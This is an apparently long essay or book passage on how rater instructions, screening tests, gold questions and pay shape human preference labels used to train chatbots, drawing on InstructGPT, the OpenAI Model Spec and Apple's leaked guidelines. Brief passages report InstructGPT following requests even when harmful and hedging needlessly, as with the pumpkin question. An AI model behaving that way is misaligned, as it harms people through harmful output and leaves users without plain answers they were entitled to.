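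Ouyang and colleagues do not report giving raters the same pairs under both sets of instructions, so the paper does not show how many labels changed. There is reason to think the order of priorities made no difference on many pairs. Nearly half of the customers' requests asked the model to generate text, and another 11% asked it to brainstorm. A rater comparing stories about a bear at the beach rarely has to choose between helpfulness and harmlessness. The largest InstructGPT model, trained with helpfulness first, also won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3, the model it started from, in the evaluation that put helpfulness last. That result would be surprising if the two standards often conflicted, although GPT-3 was a weak comparison because it often failed at the task altogether.

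On requests where the standards conflict, the finished model behaved much as the training instructions would suggest. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it usually follows the user's instruction even if the result could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

They trace another habit to the instructions more tentatively. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and went through the factors. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode. They had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or honestly admitting what one does not know, and they suspect that raters therefore favoured outputs that hedge and that the reward model learned to do the same.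 They did not test this, for example by retraining on labels collected without the instruction. The explanation is plausible, since raters told to reward admissions of doubt can easily reward them where no doubt exists.

The instructions printed in the paper do not mention humility, and in the Clinton example they tell raters to reject a vague answer. Someone who read only that version would not have predicted the hedging.

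A rule in the instructions can also fail to affect the model's behavior. InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises. For example, when a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The evaluation instructions told raters to prefer outputs that reject a false premise, but Ouyang and colleagues suspect that few training prompts contained one. A reward model can learn a rule only from comparisons in which the rule determines which output the rater prefers, so the effect of each instruction depends on the choice of prompts.

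### An experiment with three sets of instructions

The InstructGPT paper doesn't report how much instructions alter labels. Röttger and colleagues measured something close to it in the experiment mentioned earlier. They recruited 60 raters in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them at least £16 an hour. They randomly split the raters into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, and only their instructions differed.

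| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement between pairs of raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Ignore your own feelings; apply a detailed set of criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |

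The last column corrects the agreement rate for luck. If nearly everyone answers "not hateful" nearly all the time, two raters will often agree even if neither has read the posts. Fleiss' kappa, named after the statistician Joseph Fleiss, compares the agreement that raters reached with the agreement they would have reached by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement rate, averaged over all pairs of raters and all posts. Pₑ is the agreement rate expected if raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means raters agreed no more often than by chance.

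For the descriptive group, the two figures in the table imply a chance rate of about 67%, the rate expected when roughly four labels in five are the same. The group's 73.9% is only about 7 points above chance out of a possible 33, and 7/33 is close to the reported 0.20. The prescriptive group's chance rate was about 71.5%, and its result was 22.2 points above that out of a possible 28.5, which gives 0.78.

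Correcting for chance agreement matters when comparing studies. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time, almost the same raw rate as the descriptive group. Two people picking between two answers at random would agree half the time, so, ignoring ties, the InstructGPT rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

The control group's raters received the same question about criteria as the prescriptive group, along with a definition. They agreed with each other no more than raters giving their personal opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with minimal instructions tend to use their own views, whatever the question asks for. A developer that wants everyone to apply its standard therefore has to spell it out. By the same reasoning, a dataset whose raters received only a paragraph of definitions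 probably contains more of their own opinions than its creators intended.

Röttger and colleagues tried to provoke disagreement. They used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and they balanced the groups by sex because they expected men and women to disagree about hatefulness. Ordinary posts would have produced more agreement in the descriptive and control groups and probably a smaller gap. The task was also simpler than preference annotation. Raters answered yes or no about a post of at most 140 characters, whereas a rater comparing chatbot answers may have to weigh differences in accuracy, tone and length between two long texts. Detailed rules may therefore produce less agreement in preference annotation than they did in this study.

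High agreement is also not evidence that the rules are good. If the criteria had classed every post with a swear word as hate speech, the raters would probably have agreed even more, because swear words are easy to spot.

Raters can agree on labels without applying the same rule. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, point out that an ordinary label does not record which guideline, if any, the annotator relied on. They tested two ways of labeling 200 sentences from the news as subjective or objective, with a pair of annotators for each. One pair assigned the labels directly, which is the usual method. The other pair never saw the two categories. They marked which of 12 guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers converted these choices into labels.

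The second pair's labels agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.46 on the first hundred sentences and 0.58 on the second. Their choices of guideline agreed less, at 0.29 and 0.39, so the two people often chose the same label but cited different guidelines for it. The pair using the usual method said that they relied more on their own criteria as the work went on and consulted the guidelines mainly for hard sentences. Ruggeri and colleagues note that these people may have absorbed the guidelines by then, and that the usual method gives no way to tell. With four participants, the study can only illustrate the problem. Marking the guidelines took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, against 60 for the usual method, which may be why commercial projects rarely record the reason for each label.

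### What raters copy from examples

Most instructions contain worked examples as well as rules, and people learn unintended lessons from the examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing how well models understand language. Data workers had written the test questions after reading instructions that included about eight sample questions on average. For each dataset, the researchers identified the most common phrase pattern in the samples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions.

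On average, 73% of the sample questions in a dataset shared one pattern, and about 61% of the questions that workers then wrote had the same pattern. In one dataset on how long events last, every sample question used "how long", as did 88% of the workers' questions, although people can ask about duration in many other ways. In five datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions.

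Workers might have used the patterns even without seeing samples, if those were just the natural way to phrase such questions. To check, Parmar and colleagues compared questions written with and without samples for two of the datasets. The dominant pattern was much rarer when workers had seen no samples. The researchers also found that smaller models trained only on questions with the pattern scored about a quarter lower on questions without it. They worry about "whether we are modeling the dataset creator's instructions, rather than the task".

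These workers were writing questions, not choosing between chatbot answers, so the percentages do not carry over to preference data. The finding applies more directly to the example answers that InstructGPT's raters also wrote, which OpenAI used to train the model before any comparisons. The raters could have copied the style of whatever samples they saw. Comparisons plausibly carry a similar risk, but this is a guess. If the preferred answer in each worked example happens to have bullet points, raters may learn to favour bullet points, and the data will then contain a preference that the developer never intended and the raters may never have had.

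Parmar and colleagues recommend showing different workers different samples and checking for repeated patterns during the work. Adding more samples is not enough by itself, since the datasets in which workers exaggerated the pattern had relatively many samples.

### Guidelines after ChatGPT

Three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI faced complaints that ChatGPT was politically biased. The company replied with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), which describes a process much like the one for InstructGPT. "Reviewers" rate possible outputs and "follow guidelines that we provide them". Some guidance is specific, such as not completing requests for illegal content, and some is general, such as avoiding a position on controversial topics. OpenAI met the reviewers every week to answer questions and clarify the guidance. It also wrote that it learned a lot from their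 expertise, so the reviewers may have influenced the guidelines, but it gave no example of one they had changed.

At the same time, OpenAI published part of the guidelines as *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, which covers inappropriate requests and "culture war" topics, among others. Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’* that the chatbot was supposed to answer a request for pornography with that phrase, and to discuss a subject like racism by describing other people's viewpoints without judging any group as good or bad.

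OpenAI stressed that reviewers should not favour any political group and called any remaining bias a bug. A reviewer who believed that one side of a dispute was plainly right still had to reward the answer that did not say so. This neutrality was the company's choice, and other companies have chosen differently.

According to CBS News, a Business Insider investigation found that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, told its "AI tutors" to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". In onboarding documents, xAI also told tutors that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. If an OpenAI reviewer and an xAI tutor compared a balanced answer on a disputed subject with one that takes a side, they could choose different answers while following their instructions, and both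 companies could describe the result as human preferences.

OpenAI's later guidance narrows this contrast somewhat. In its *Model Spec* (2024), a public statement of how its models should behave, the company asks for the strongest case for each significant viewpoint but also for a clear account of how much support each one has. OpenAI intended the document as guidelines for "researchers and data labelers" producing RLHF data. The company had not yet used the document in that form, but had based parts of it on documentation from earlier RLHF work.

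The Spec sets out broad objectives, firm rules, and defaults that users and customers can override. OpenAI writes that the objectives "only provide a partial order on preferences", meaning they rank some pairs of responses but not others. The rules and defaults settle many of the remaining pairs, so much of the ordering is set before any rater sees a response. For medical questions, the default is to give information but not advice that only a professional may give, and to add a short disclaimer and a suggestion to see a professional. A rater following this default would pick the cautious headache answer.

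One of the objectives is to "reflect well on OpenAI". The corresponding goal in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI has since explained that such goals are background for interpreting the rules, not direct instructions to the model. Still, the standard partly reflects the company's interest in its own reputation, which users may not share.

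It is less clear whether raters work from the Spec today. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers as the people the Spec is meant to help. It does not list raters, although they may well use documents derived from the Spec.

### Apple's leaked rulebook

Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* summarises a confidential 170-page Apple document, dated 27 January 2025, that an anonymous source leaked to the site. Apple did not respond to the site's request for comment. The document tells raters how to judge a digital assistant's replies. Its stated purpose is evaluation, so Apple may have used the ratings to test a model without training one on them.

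A rater first checks whether the user's request is clear and appropriate, then scores each reply on instruction-following, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction. After scoring, the rater compares two replies and marks one as much better, better or slightly better, or both as the same. The rater should always rank truthful and safe replies above misleading or harmful ones.

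Many of the rules are very specific. A reply that misses a requested word count by 5% still counts as fully following instructions. A British user should read "colour" and "football", but a Canadian who asks for a reading list should not get only Canadian authors. When replies are close in quality, raters can ask which one they would rather receive as the user. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters nearly the same test.

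Apple limits when raters can rate a reply "Highly Satisfying". If a rater has marked the reply as less than fully truthful, badly written, too wordy, even slightly harmful, or failing to follow instructions, the software shows an error and blocks that rating. A rater who loves a funny, accurate reply that runs too long can record that it was too long or that it was highly satisfying, but not both. The satisfaction score therefore reflects whether a reply passed Apple's other tests first, and whether the rater liked it only after that.

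The list of harms covers hate speech, encouragement of suicide, disinformation and privacy risks. It also includes anything related to Apple's brand, company news, people and products. Search Engine Land does not report how raters should score replies in that last category, so the category may only mark them for closer review. Even so, a researcher who treated these labels as a survey of what people find harmful would be counting Apple's commercial concerns as harms.

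Later that year the guidelines became the subject of a political dispute. According to MobileSyrup (2025), Politico had seen two versions from an Apple subcontractor in Barcelona, one from 2024 and one from after Donald Trump's return to the presidency. Politico reported that in the newer version Apple asked for greater care with diversity programmes, elections and vaccines, and for closer attention to answers about Trump's supporters and Apple itself. AppleInsider dates the update to March 2025 and reports that about 200 people were doing this work in Barcelona.

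Apple rejected the account, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. Apple and the subcontractor, Transperfect, both denied any change of "policy". AppleInsider, which considers the report slanted, notes that neither denied updating the guidelines regularly. Apple's motive is therefore disputed, but the fact that the instructions changed is not. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates earlier versions to 23 September and 11 November 2024, so with the January document Apple had issued three versions in about four months. Labels from one long project can follow several standards, and if the dataset records no version numbers, its users cannot tell which standard each label followed.

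### The case for detailed instructions

Detailed instructions are still useful. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater, and with only one rater, vague instructions make each label depend partly on who happened to receive the item. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, a second rater would have contradicted the first on 26% of posts in the descriptive group and 6% in the group with detailed criteria. Variation that depends on who rated the item doesn't help a person who asks a chatbot about a legal problem.

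Someone also has to decide how to trade one value against another. OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model could not work out the right behaviour from "be helpful and safe", because people disagree about these trade-offs and intelligence does not settle them. The same is true of raters. If a developer does not say how much risk is worth how much usefulness, 40 contractors will each decide differently, and nobody will have to defend the result. OpenAI reports that writing trade-offs down precisely often led its own staff to agree, because it made the disagreement concrete.

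If the developer publishes its rules, outsiders can dispute them. OpenAI says a public standard also helps people tell whether a model's odd behaviour is intended or a bug, and makes changes to the rules visible. The company says it has made many changes to its Model Spec in response to public feedback.

Google has set a precedent for publishing rater instructions in web search. More than 10,000 people rate its search results, and Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* notes that the guidelines they use are public. According to Search Engine Roundtable, copies kept leaking until Google began to publish them. The ratings help Google test its ranking systems and do not directly change the order of results, so Google may have had less to lose by publishing than a company training a chatbot. But publishing the guidelines makes arguments about changes to them much easier to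 settle. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* quotes Google as saying that a 2025 revision did not change its rating guidance, and any reader can check this by comparing the two versions. Readers could not do the same in the dispute about Apple, because they had only a newspaper's account and a company's denial.

Publishing the rules does not settle who should write them. Röttger and colleagues warn that the process can ignore minority beliefs if the people who hold them take no part. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from research, product, legal, communications and other departments approve the final text, so the group is broad but comes from one company.

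The published text may also be only part of what raters follow. OpenAI says the public version of the Spec may omit some details but is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends. It compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs rulings on particular cases because its drafters could not foresee them all. The answers that OpenAI's researchers gave in the InstructGPT chat room, and later in weekly meetings with reviewers, served a similar purpose. Courts generally publish their rulings, but a critic who has only OpenAI's published rules cannot tell how the company applied them to hard cases.

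## Selecting and auditing raters by agreement

Raters learn how to handle hard cases partly by having their work checked. In an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave raters six qualities to look for, listed roughly in order of importance, but no firm rule for trading one against another. "This is something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website," they told raters. The researchers had made many of the comparisons themselves, and during paid training the website showed raters which summary the researchers had chosen in some of them, and why. Raters kept the job if they worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

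Reviews of the field treat this as ordinary quality control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) discusses label quality in terms of agreement between researchers and raters. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as two standard criteria for screening raters. Raters who share a view that experts reject can do well on the first criterion and badly on the second.

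### Screening tests

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters from a larger pool of applicants using four criteria, which Ouyang and colleagues describe. Applicants marked which texts in a test set were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several outputs for the same request. The researchers measured how closely the marks and rankings agreed with their own. They also graded applicants' answers to some delicate requests from 1 to 7. Finally, applicants said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

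The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement on both the sensitivity marks and the rankings, and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice of raters subjectively, from anonymised results.

The two agreement tests favour people who judge as the researchers do, which is why Coyne counts them as signs of extension. The fourth criterion was meant to build a team that could recognise offensive content aimed at many different groups. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic category, so it asked applicants what they knew. An applicant from a community not represented among the researchers might flag an insult they had missed, but the first test would count her flag as an error. Because the cutoffs were soft, the researchers could still hire her, but they would have to notice why her score was low.

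A score on the sensitivity test also depends on the mix of items. If a quarter of the texts were sensitive, an applicant who marked every text as not sensitive would score 75%. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use what they remember about a user, two people checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so their agreement rate was 99.5% but their kappa was 0. Because they accepted almost every pair, their agreement doesn't show whether they would recognise one that should be rejected.

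For Llama 2, Meta tested people on their understanding of its guidelines, their agreement with its quality criteria and its rules on sensitive topics, and their reading and writing skills. Chalkidis points out that Meta described these tests for people who wrote example answers, so the raters who compared answers may not have taken them.

Short tests can't measure agreement precisely. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, used a ten-item test with answers fixed in advance and generally required eight correct. Of 33 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, 24 passed. Applicants had to confirm or reject a risk category, so a guesser would get eight or more right only about 5% of the time. The test therefore excludes most guessers, but it doesn't reliably distinguish stronger applicants from weaker ones. An applicant who would match the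 answers 75% of the time over many items has a 53% chance of passing, and one who would match them 60% of the time has a 17% chance.

### Gold questions and reviewers

After hiring raters, a vendor can keep testing them by hiding gold questions among the real items. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how Scale AI did this for OpenAI. Scale taught the task to a few raters it trusted and had them label many items. Items on which several of them agreed became gold questions. Scale mixed these into the work of its freelancers, who at first could not tell them from real items. The company kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, adjusted the number of gold questions accordingly, and dropped freelancers who did badly.

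The answers to these gold questions came mainly from Scale's trusted raters, although Scale sometimes compared labels with a few that the researchers had supplied. Ziegler and colleagues later measured agreement on a task in which raters chose the best of four summaries, where random choices would agree 25% of the time. Raters agreed with each other 46% of the time but with a researcher only 38% of the time, while two researchers agreed 61% of the time. The checks had apparently selected raters who judged more like each other than like the researchers. On a second task, choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story, raters agreed slightly more with the researchers than with each other, so gold questions don't always have this effect. These figures also have margins of error of several points.

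Stiennon and colleagues, working at OpenAI the following year, supervised their raters more closely. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers calculate agreement rates and show raters where they had differed from others. They held office hours, discussed disagreements with some raters by video call, and fired the lowest performers. To check whether raters' standards were shifting over time, they kept including comparisons between the same two sources of summaries and tracked how often raters favoured each one. The rate stayed roughly constant.

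Another common check is to have a second person review the work. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI often had a second rater comment in detail on the first rater's work and let the first respond. A rater who had a good reason for an unusual choice could give it, which a gold question does not allow.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe a stricter system. The researchers, at Peking University, hired a local annotation firm instead of an international platform so that they could oversee the work more directly and meet face to face. Candidates had to match the researchers' answer keys on at least 90% of test items, and about 70 of roughly 200 passed. The firm's reviewers then checked every finished batch against the researchers' standards. Finally, the researchers sampled at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed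 with at least 90% of the sampled labels. Two researchers had to approve any rejection.

Each label in this dataset therefore came from someone selected for agreement with the researchers, and passed two reviews based on the researchers' standards. Dai and colleagues chose 90% partly because perfect agreement would be unrealistic and too expensive. They also warn that aiming for perfect agreement could introduce additional biases from the research team. A 90% threshold carries some of the same risk, depending on the items. Their raters also sorted answers by 14 categories of harm, and 90% agreement is probably easier to reach on that task than on close comparisons.

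Developers have published little about their checks since 2023, so recent practice is easier to see in research datasets. In *BenchPreS* (2026), another benchmark on remembered preferences, three people labelled each item, and the researchers kept only the items where all three agreed. For example, they excluded cases where some people would find an unusual format easier to read and others would find it out of place in a formal message. This avoids penalizing anyone for an unusual answer, but the remaining labels cannot show whose judgment would prevail on the items where people disagreed.

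*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected something closer to preferences in the everyday sense. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive and were not told to favour more personalised answers. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour, leaving 821 judgments from 87 people. Attention checks remove people who are not reading, without excluding those who have unusual tastes.

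### Anthropic's lighter selection

Anthropic did not use an agreement test in 2022, partly for practical reasons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They therefore spot-checked raters' writing, which was easier than checking their choices. They started with experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk and assessed only the most prolific, about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data.

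The raters were largely free to define "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. On about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor.

Some of this disagreement was probably noise in individual choices. The largest reward model trained on the raters' choices matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the raters did, presumably because fitting many choices at once averages out slips. Similarly, when Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their 320 comparisons were unrepresentative, because the reward model did worse on them than on the full test set.

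One drawback of Anthropic's approach was that raters often preferred answers with broken web links, even though the researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful". Gold questions on such answers would have caught this, and would have tested raters on fact rather than taste.

Anthropic didn't filter its raters by agreement, but they still weren't a cross-section of the public. Its researchers spot-checked raters' writing and chose people whose writing they liked, which favours fluent, educated people with time for long conversations. According to Chalkidis, the raters were all based in the US, 68% were white, and more than 70% had a university degree. Their labels probably still reflect more of their own judgment than the InstructGPT raters' labels do.

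### What a 75% cutoff requires

How much a rater must imitate others' judgments to meet a 75% cutoff depends on how often the rater would have given the expected answer anyway.

Suppose a rater takes a test of 100 pairs. On 70 of them, her own taste and the developer's rubric favour the same answer, so she matches the researchers whichever one she follows. On the other 30, taste and rubric conflict, and she follows the rubric in a fraction f of cases. Her agreement rate is

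0.70 + 0.30f

To reach 75%, she needs to follow the rubric on only five of the 30 contested pairs (f = 1/6) and can follow her own taste on the other 25. To reach 90%, she needs to follow the rubric on 20 of the 30 (f = 2/3).

So far the researchers have always applied the rubric correctly, but real researchers make mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found that two researchers agreed on only 73% of comparisons, give or take four points. Suppose each researcher's answer is wrong at random 15% of the time. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time.

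Let A be the share of pairs on which the rater gives the answer that the rubric really supports. A researcher's answer matches hers if both are right or both are wrong, so her measured agreement is

0.85A + 0.15(1 − A) = 0.15 + 0.70A

To score 75%, she now needs A ≈ 0.857 and therefore f ≈ 0.52, which means following the rubric on about 16 of the 30 contested pairs instead of five. Even a perfect rater would average only 85%, so anyone who met a 90% cutoff would do so by luck. A researcher tested against a colleague's answers would, on average, score just below the 75% cutoff.

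The table shows the values of f needed under other assumptions. "Overlap" is the share of pairs on which the rater's taste matches the rubric.

| Cutoff | Researchers' error rate | Overlap 60% | Overlap 70% | Overlap 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 75% | 5% | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 75% | 15% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
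| 90% | 15% | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable |

A 75% cutoff can thus require a rater to set her own taste aside on nearly two thirds of contested pairs or on none, depending on the overlap and the noise. The cutoff is hard to interpret without knowing both. In the example with 70% overlap and 15% errors, a rater who ignored the rubric would score 64%. This is close to the 63% that Anthropic found among unfiltered raters, but the match may be a coincidence because the example's overlap is invented.

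The calculation treats researchers' disagreements as random slips. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that many of their disagreements were slips, or at least that the researchers changed their first answers. If researchers instead have stable differences in taste, raters have no single standard to match, and an applicant's result depends partly on which researcher labelled the test.

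A developer could measure both missing quantities, the overlap by having people who have never seen the instructions label the test items by their own taste, and the noise by having two researchers label the items independently. Ouyang and colleagues quote the 73% figure from the summarisation project as a benchmark for their own raters, but that project's task was narrower than InstructGPT's.

### Carelessness and the incentive models

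Developers can reply that agreement checks are meant to catch carelessness and fraud. The work is repetitive, raters are often paid by the task, and a person who clicks without reading can finish far more of it. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, quote a Reddit user who reported earning almost $2,000 on Outlier, a platform for this kind of work, and complained that others had "tried to cheat and scam the system". A rater who chooses at random will agree with researchers about half the time, so a 75% cutoff will soon catch them. If nobody removed such raters, the data would include labels that represent no one's preferences.

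This reply is right about raters who answer at random, but less convincing about those whose agreement scores are merely low. Stiennon and colleagues tried training reward models without the labels of raters who agreed less often, and this did not help. The result suggests that a lower agreement rate was a poor sign of useless work, though it doesn't show that all filtering is useless, because these raters had already passed the initial screening.

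Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, try to define careful work without assuming a correct answer. They start from the premise that a comparison usually has no true label, since people may legitimately prefer different answers. In their model, a rater treats a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. On the careful items, she chooses as a random member of the population might. If an expert labels the same items, the two agree with probability

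(1 + c̄η) / 2

where c̄ measures how closely careful choices match the expert's on average. It is 1 if they always match and −1 if they never do.

A low score can mean that a rater is inattentive or that her taste differs from the rubric. Suppose two raters take the 100-pair test, and the researchers' answers contain no errors. The first reads every pair carefully and always follows her own taste, which agrees with the rubric on 70 pairs, so she scores 70%. The second tries to follow the rubric but pays attention to only 40 pairs and flips a coin on the other 60, so he scores 40 + 30 = 70% on average. For her, η is 1 and c̄ is 0.4, and for him η is 0.4 and c̄ is 1. The score depends only on the product c̄η, which is 0.4 for both, and both fall below the 75% cutoff.

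Liu, Wang and colleagues also object to expert audits on practical grounds. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal audit would need 100 to 500 labels per rater to be reliable, because most pairs were close calls. If a rater labels 1,000 items a week, a company that could afford such audits could have the experts label the data instead, though it would then need a way to check the experts.

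They propose giving raters some items twice and comparing their two answers. A rater repeats her choice with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ captures how unstable her choices are even when she is careful. If δ is 0, the careful rater in the example repeats herself every time and the careless one only 70% of the time. She passes despite disagreeing with the researchers, because the test compares her only with herself.

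How well this works depends on how stable people's preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days and favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had called one answer "much" better (74%) than "slightly" better (59%). Ten people are too few to settle the figure, but if 68% is typical of careful raters, the careless one in the example would repeat himself about 57% of the time, and telling them apart would take roughly a hundred repeated items. The method also can't catch a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either one, because his choices will be perfectly consistent.

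In a paper with the same first author as the other, Liu, Cai and colleagues return to gold questions but restrict which items can serve. A good gold question looks like any other item and has a nearly certain answer, so a wrong choice suggests inattention rather than a different taste. They select the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. In an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, these questions separated better raters from worse ones more sharply than items containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option", which are easy to spot.

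This design does much to separate attention from conformity. Its weakness is that the reward model's confidence comes from earlier labels. If earlier raters followed a rule that always favoured cautious medical answers, the model may be very confident about the headache answers even though ordinary people would disagree about them. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts review the selected items. People who have not read the instructions would be a better safeguard, because experts may know the rule.

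Both papers also study pay. In the simplest scheme, the company pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing the check. As the check gets longer, a rater can predict more accurately whether she will pass, so she gains by reducing her effort towards the lowest level that still earns the bonus.

In these models, a rater chooses only how much care to take. Real raters can also read a pair carefully, form a view and then submit the answer they expect the expert to give. A bonus for agreeing with an expert encourages this as well as attention, and so does the threat of losing access to the work. Gold questions with obvious answers create much less pressure to do this, because a rater's own choice will usually match the expected one.

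### Telling the two uses apart

An auditor who wants to know whether checks removed careless raters or dissenting ones should start with the test items. On the 100-pair test, the careful dissenter gets all 70 uncontested pairs right and all 30 contested pairs wrong. The careless rater gets about 49 of the 70 and 21 of the 30. Both score about 70 overall, but a check limited to uncontested pairs would pass the dissenter and fail the careless rater. A vendor's gold questions probably test attention if they are mostly items on which people agree without instructions. If they are mostly close calls settled by the developer's policy, they test whether a rater can apply that policy.

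The labels of dismissed raters can also help show whether they answered at random or applied a different standard. Raters who answer at random contradict themselves on repeated items and agree with each other only half the time. If dismissed raters were about as self-consistent as those who stayed, and tended to depart from the expected answers in the same direction, they probably shared a standard that the developer did not want.

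How researchers respond to surprising judgments also matters. Raters judging news summaries for Stiennon and colleagues preferred an article's first three sentences to the news site's reference summary. The researchers suspected an error and examined 143 of these judgments. In 20 of them, raters had strongly favoured the opening sentences. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters' choices made sense. If the project had used agreement only to enforce the researchers' view, those 20 judgments would have counted against the raters.

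To make these comparisons, an auditor needs the test items, the expected answers and the records of dismissed raters, but the vendor often holds them. Ziegler and colleagues note that Scale did not show customers any details of its quality control.

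## Pay, dependence and the pressure to match the client

A gold question puts pressure on a rater only if she has something to lose by failing it. A retired teacher who compares chatbot answers for an hour a week can submit the answer she believes in, because she loses only a pastime if the vendor drops her. Someone who pays the rent with this work has reason to think about which answer the reviewer expects. Sociologists who study data work argue more broadly that poverty and dependence make data workers obedient, so their labels reflect the views of the company that ordered them. Most of the evidence for this comes from people who label images and social media posts, and it is unclear how much applies to people who compare answers.

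### Image labelling in Buenos Aires and Sofia

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two firms that label images for other companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They conducted 24 interviews with labellers, managers and engineers. Both firms deliberately hired people from poor or vulnerable groups, which the industry calls impact sourcing. The Buenos Aires firm employed about 200 data workers, mainly from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia firm used about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture.

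Miceli and colleagues studied the people above the labellers, whereas earlier research had mostly looked for bias in the labellers' own opinions. A labeller's question went to a reviewer, then a team leader, then the quality department. If nobody there could answer it, the client decided. People at both firms told the researchers, in varying words, that "quality" meant doing what the client expects.

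A prospective client sent a team of labellers in Buenos Aires video from a petrol station and let them decide how to categorise the vehicles. This freedom, which critics say labellers lack, made them uneasy. They argued over whether an SUV is a car and whether ambulances need their own category, and several worried about what the client wanted. Nati, a quality analyst, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." The client had given the same job to several firms and planned to hire the best, so a bad guess could lose them the contract. Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client corrected it. She concluded that she had been wrong, and apparently did not consider that she and the client might have disagreed.

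Miceli and colleagues explain such reactions with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that others accept as legitimate and natural. A foreman who orders a worker to write "truck" on a van has ordinary power over her. If she comes to believe the van is a truck, he has symbolic power too. In the two firms, workers mostly took for granted that the labels were correct and that the client was the right person to say so.

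The Sofia firm, for instance, sorted faces from phone galleries by sex, age band and ethnicity. The researchers found these judgments far from straightforward, and their questions surprised Ali, who managed the project. "Everything is clear!" he said, zooming in on wrinkles that the researcher could hardly see.

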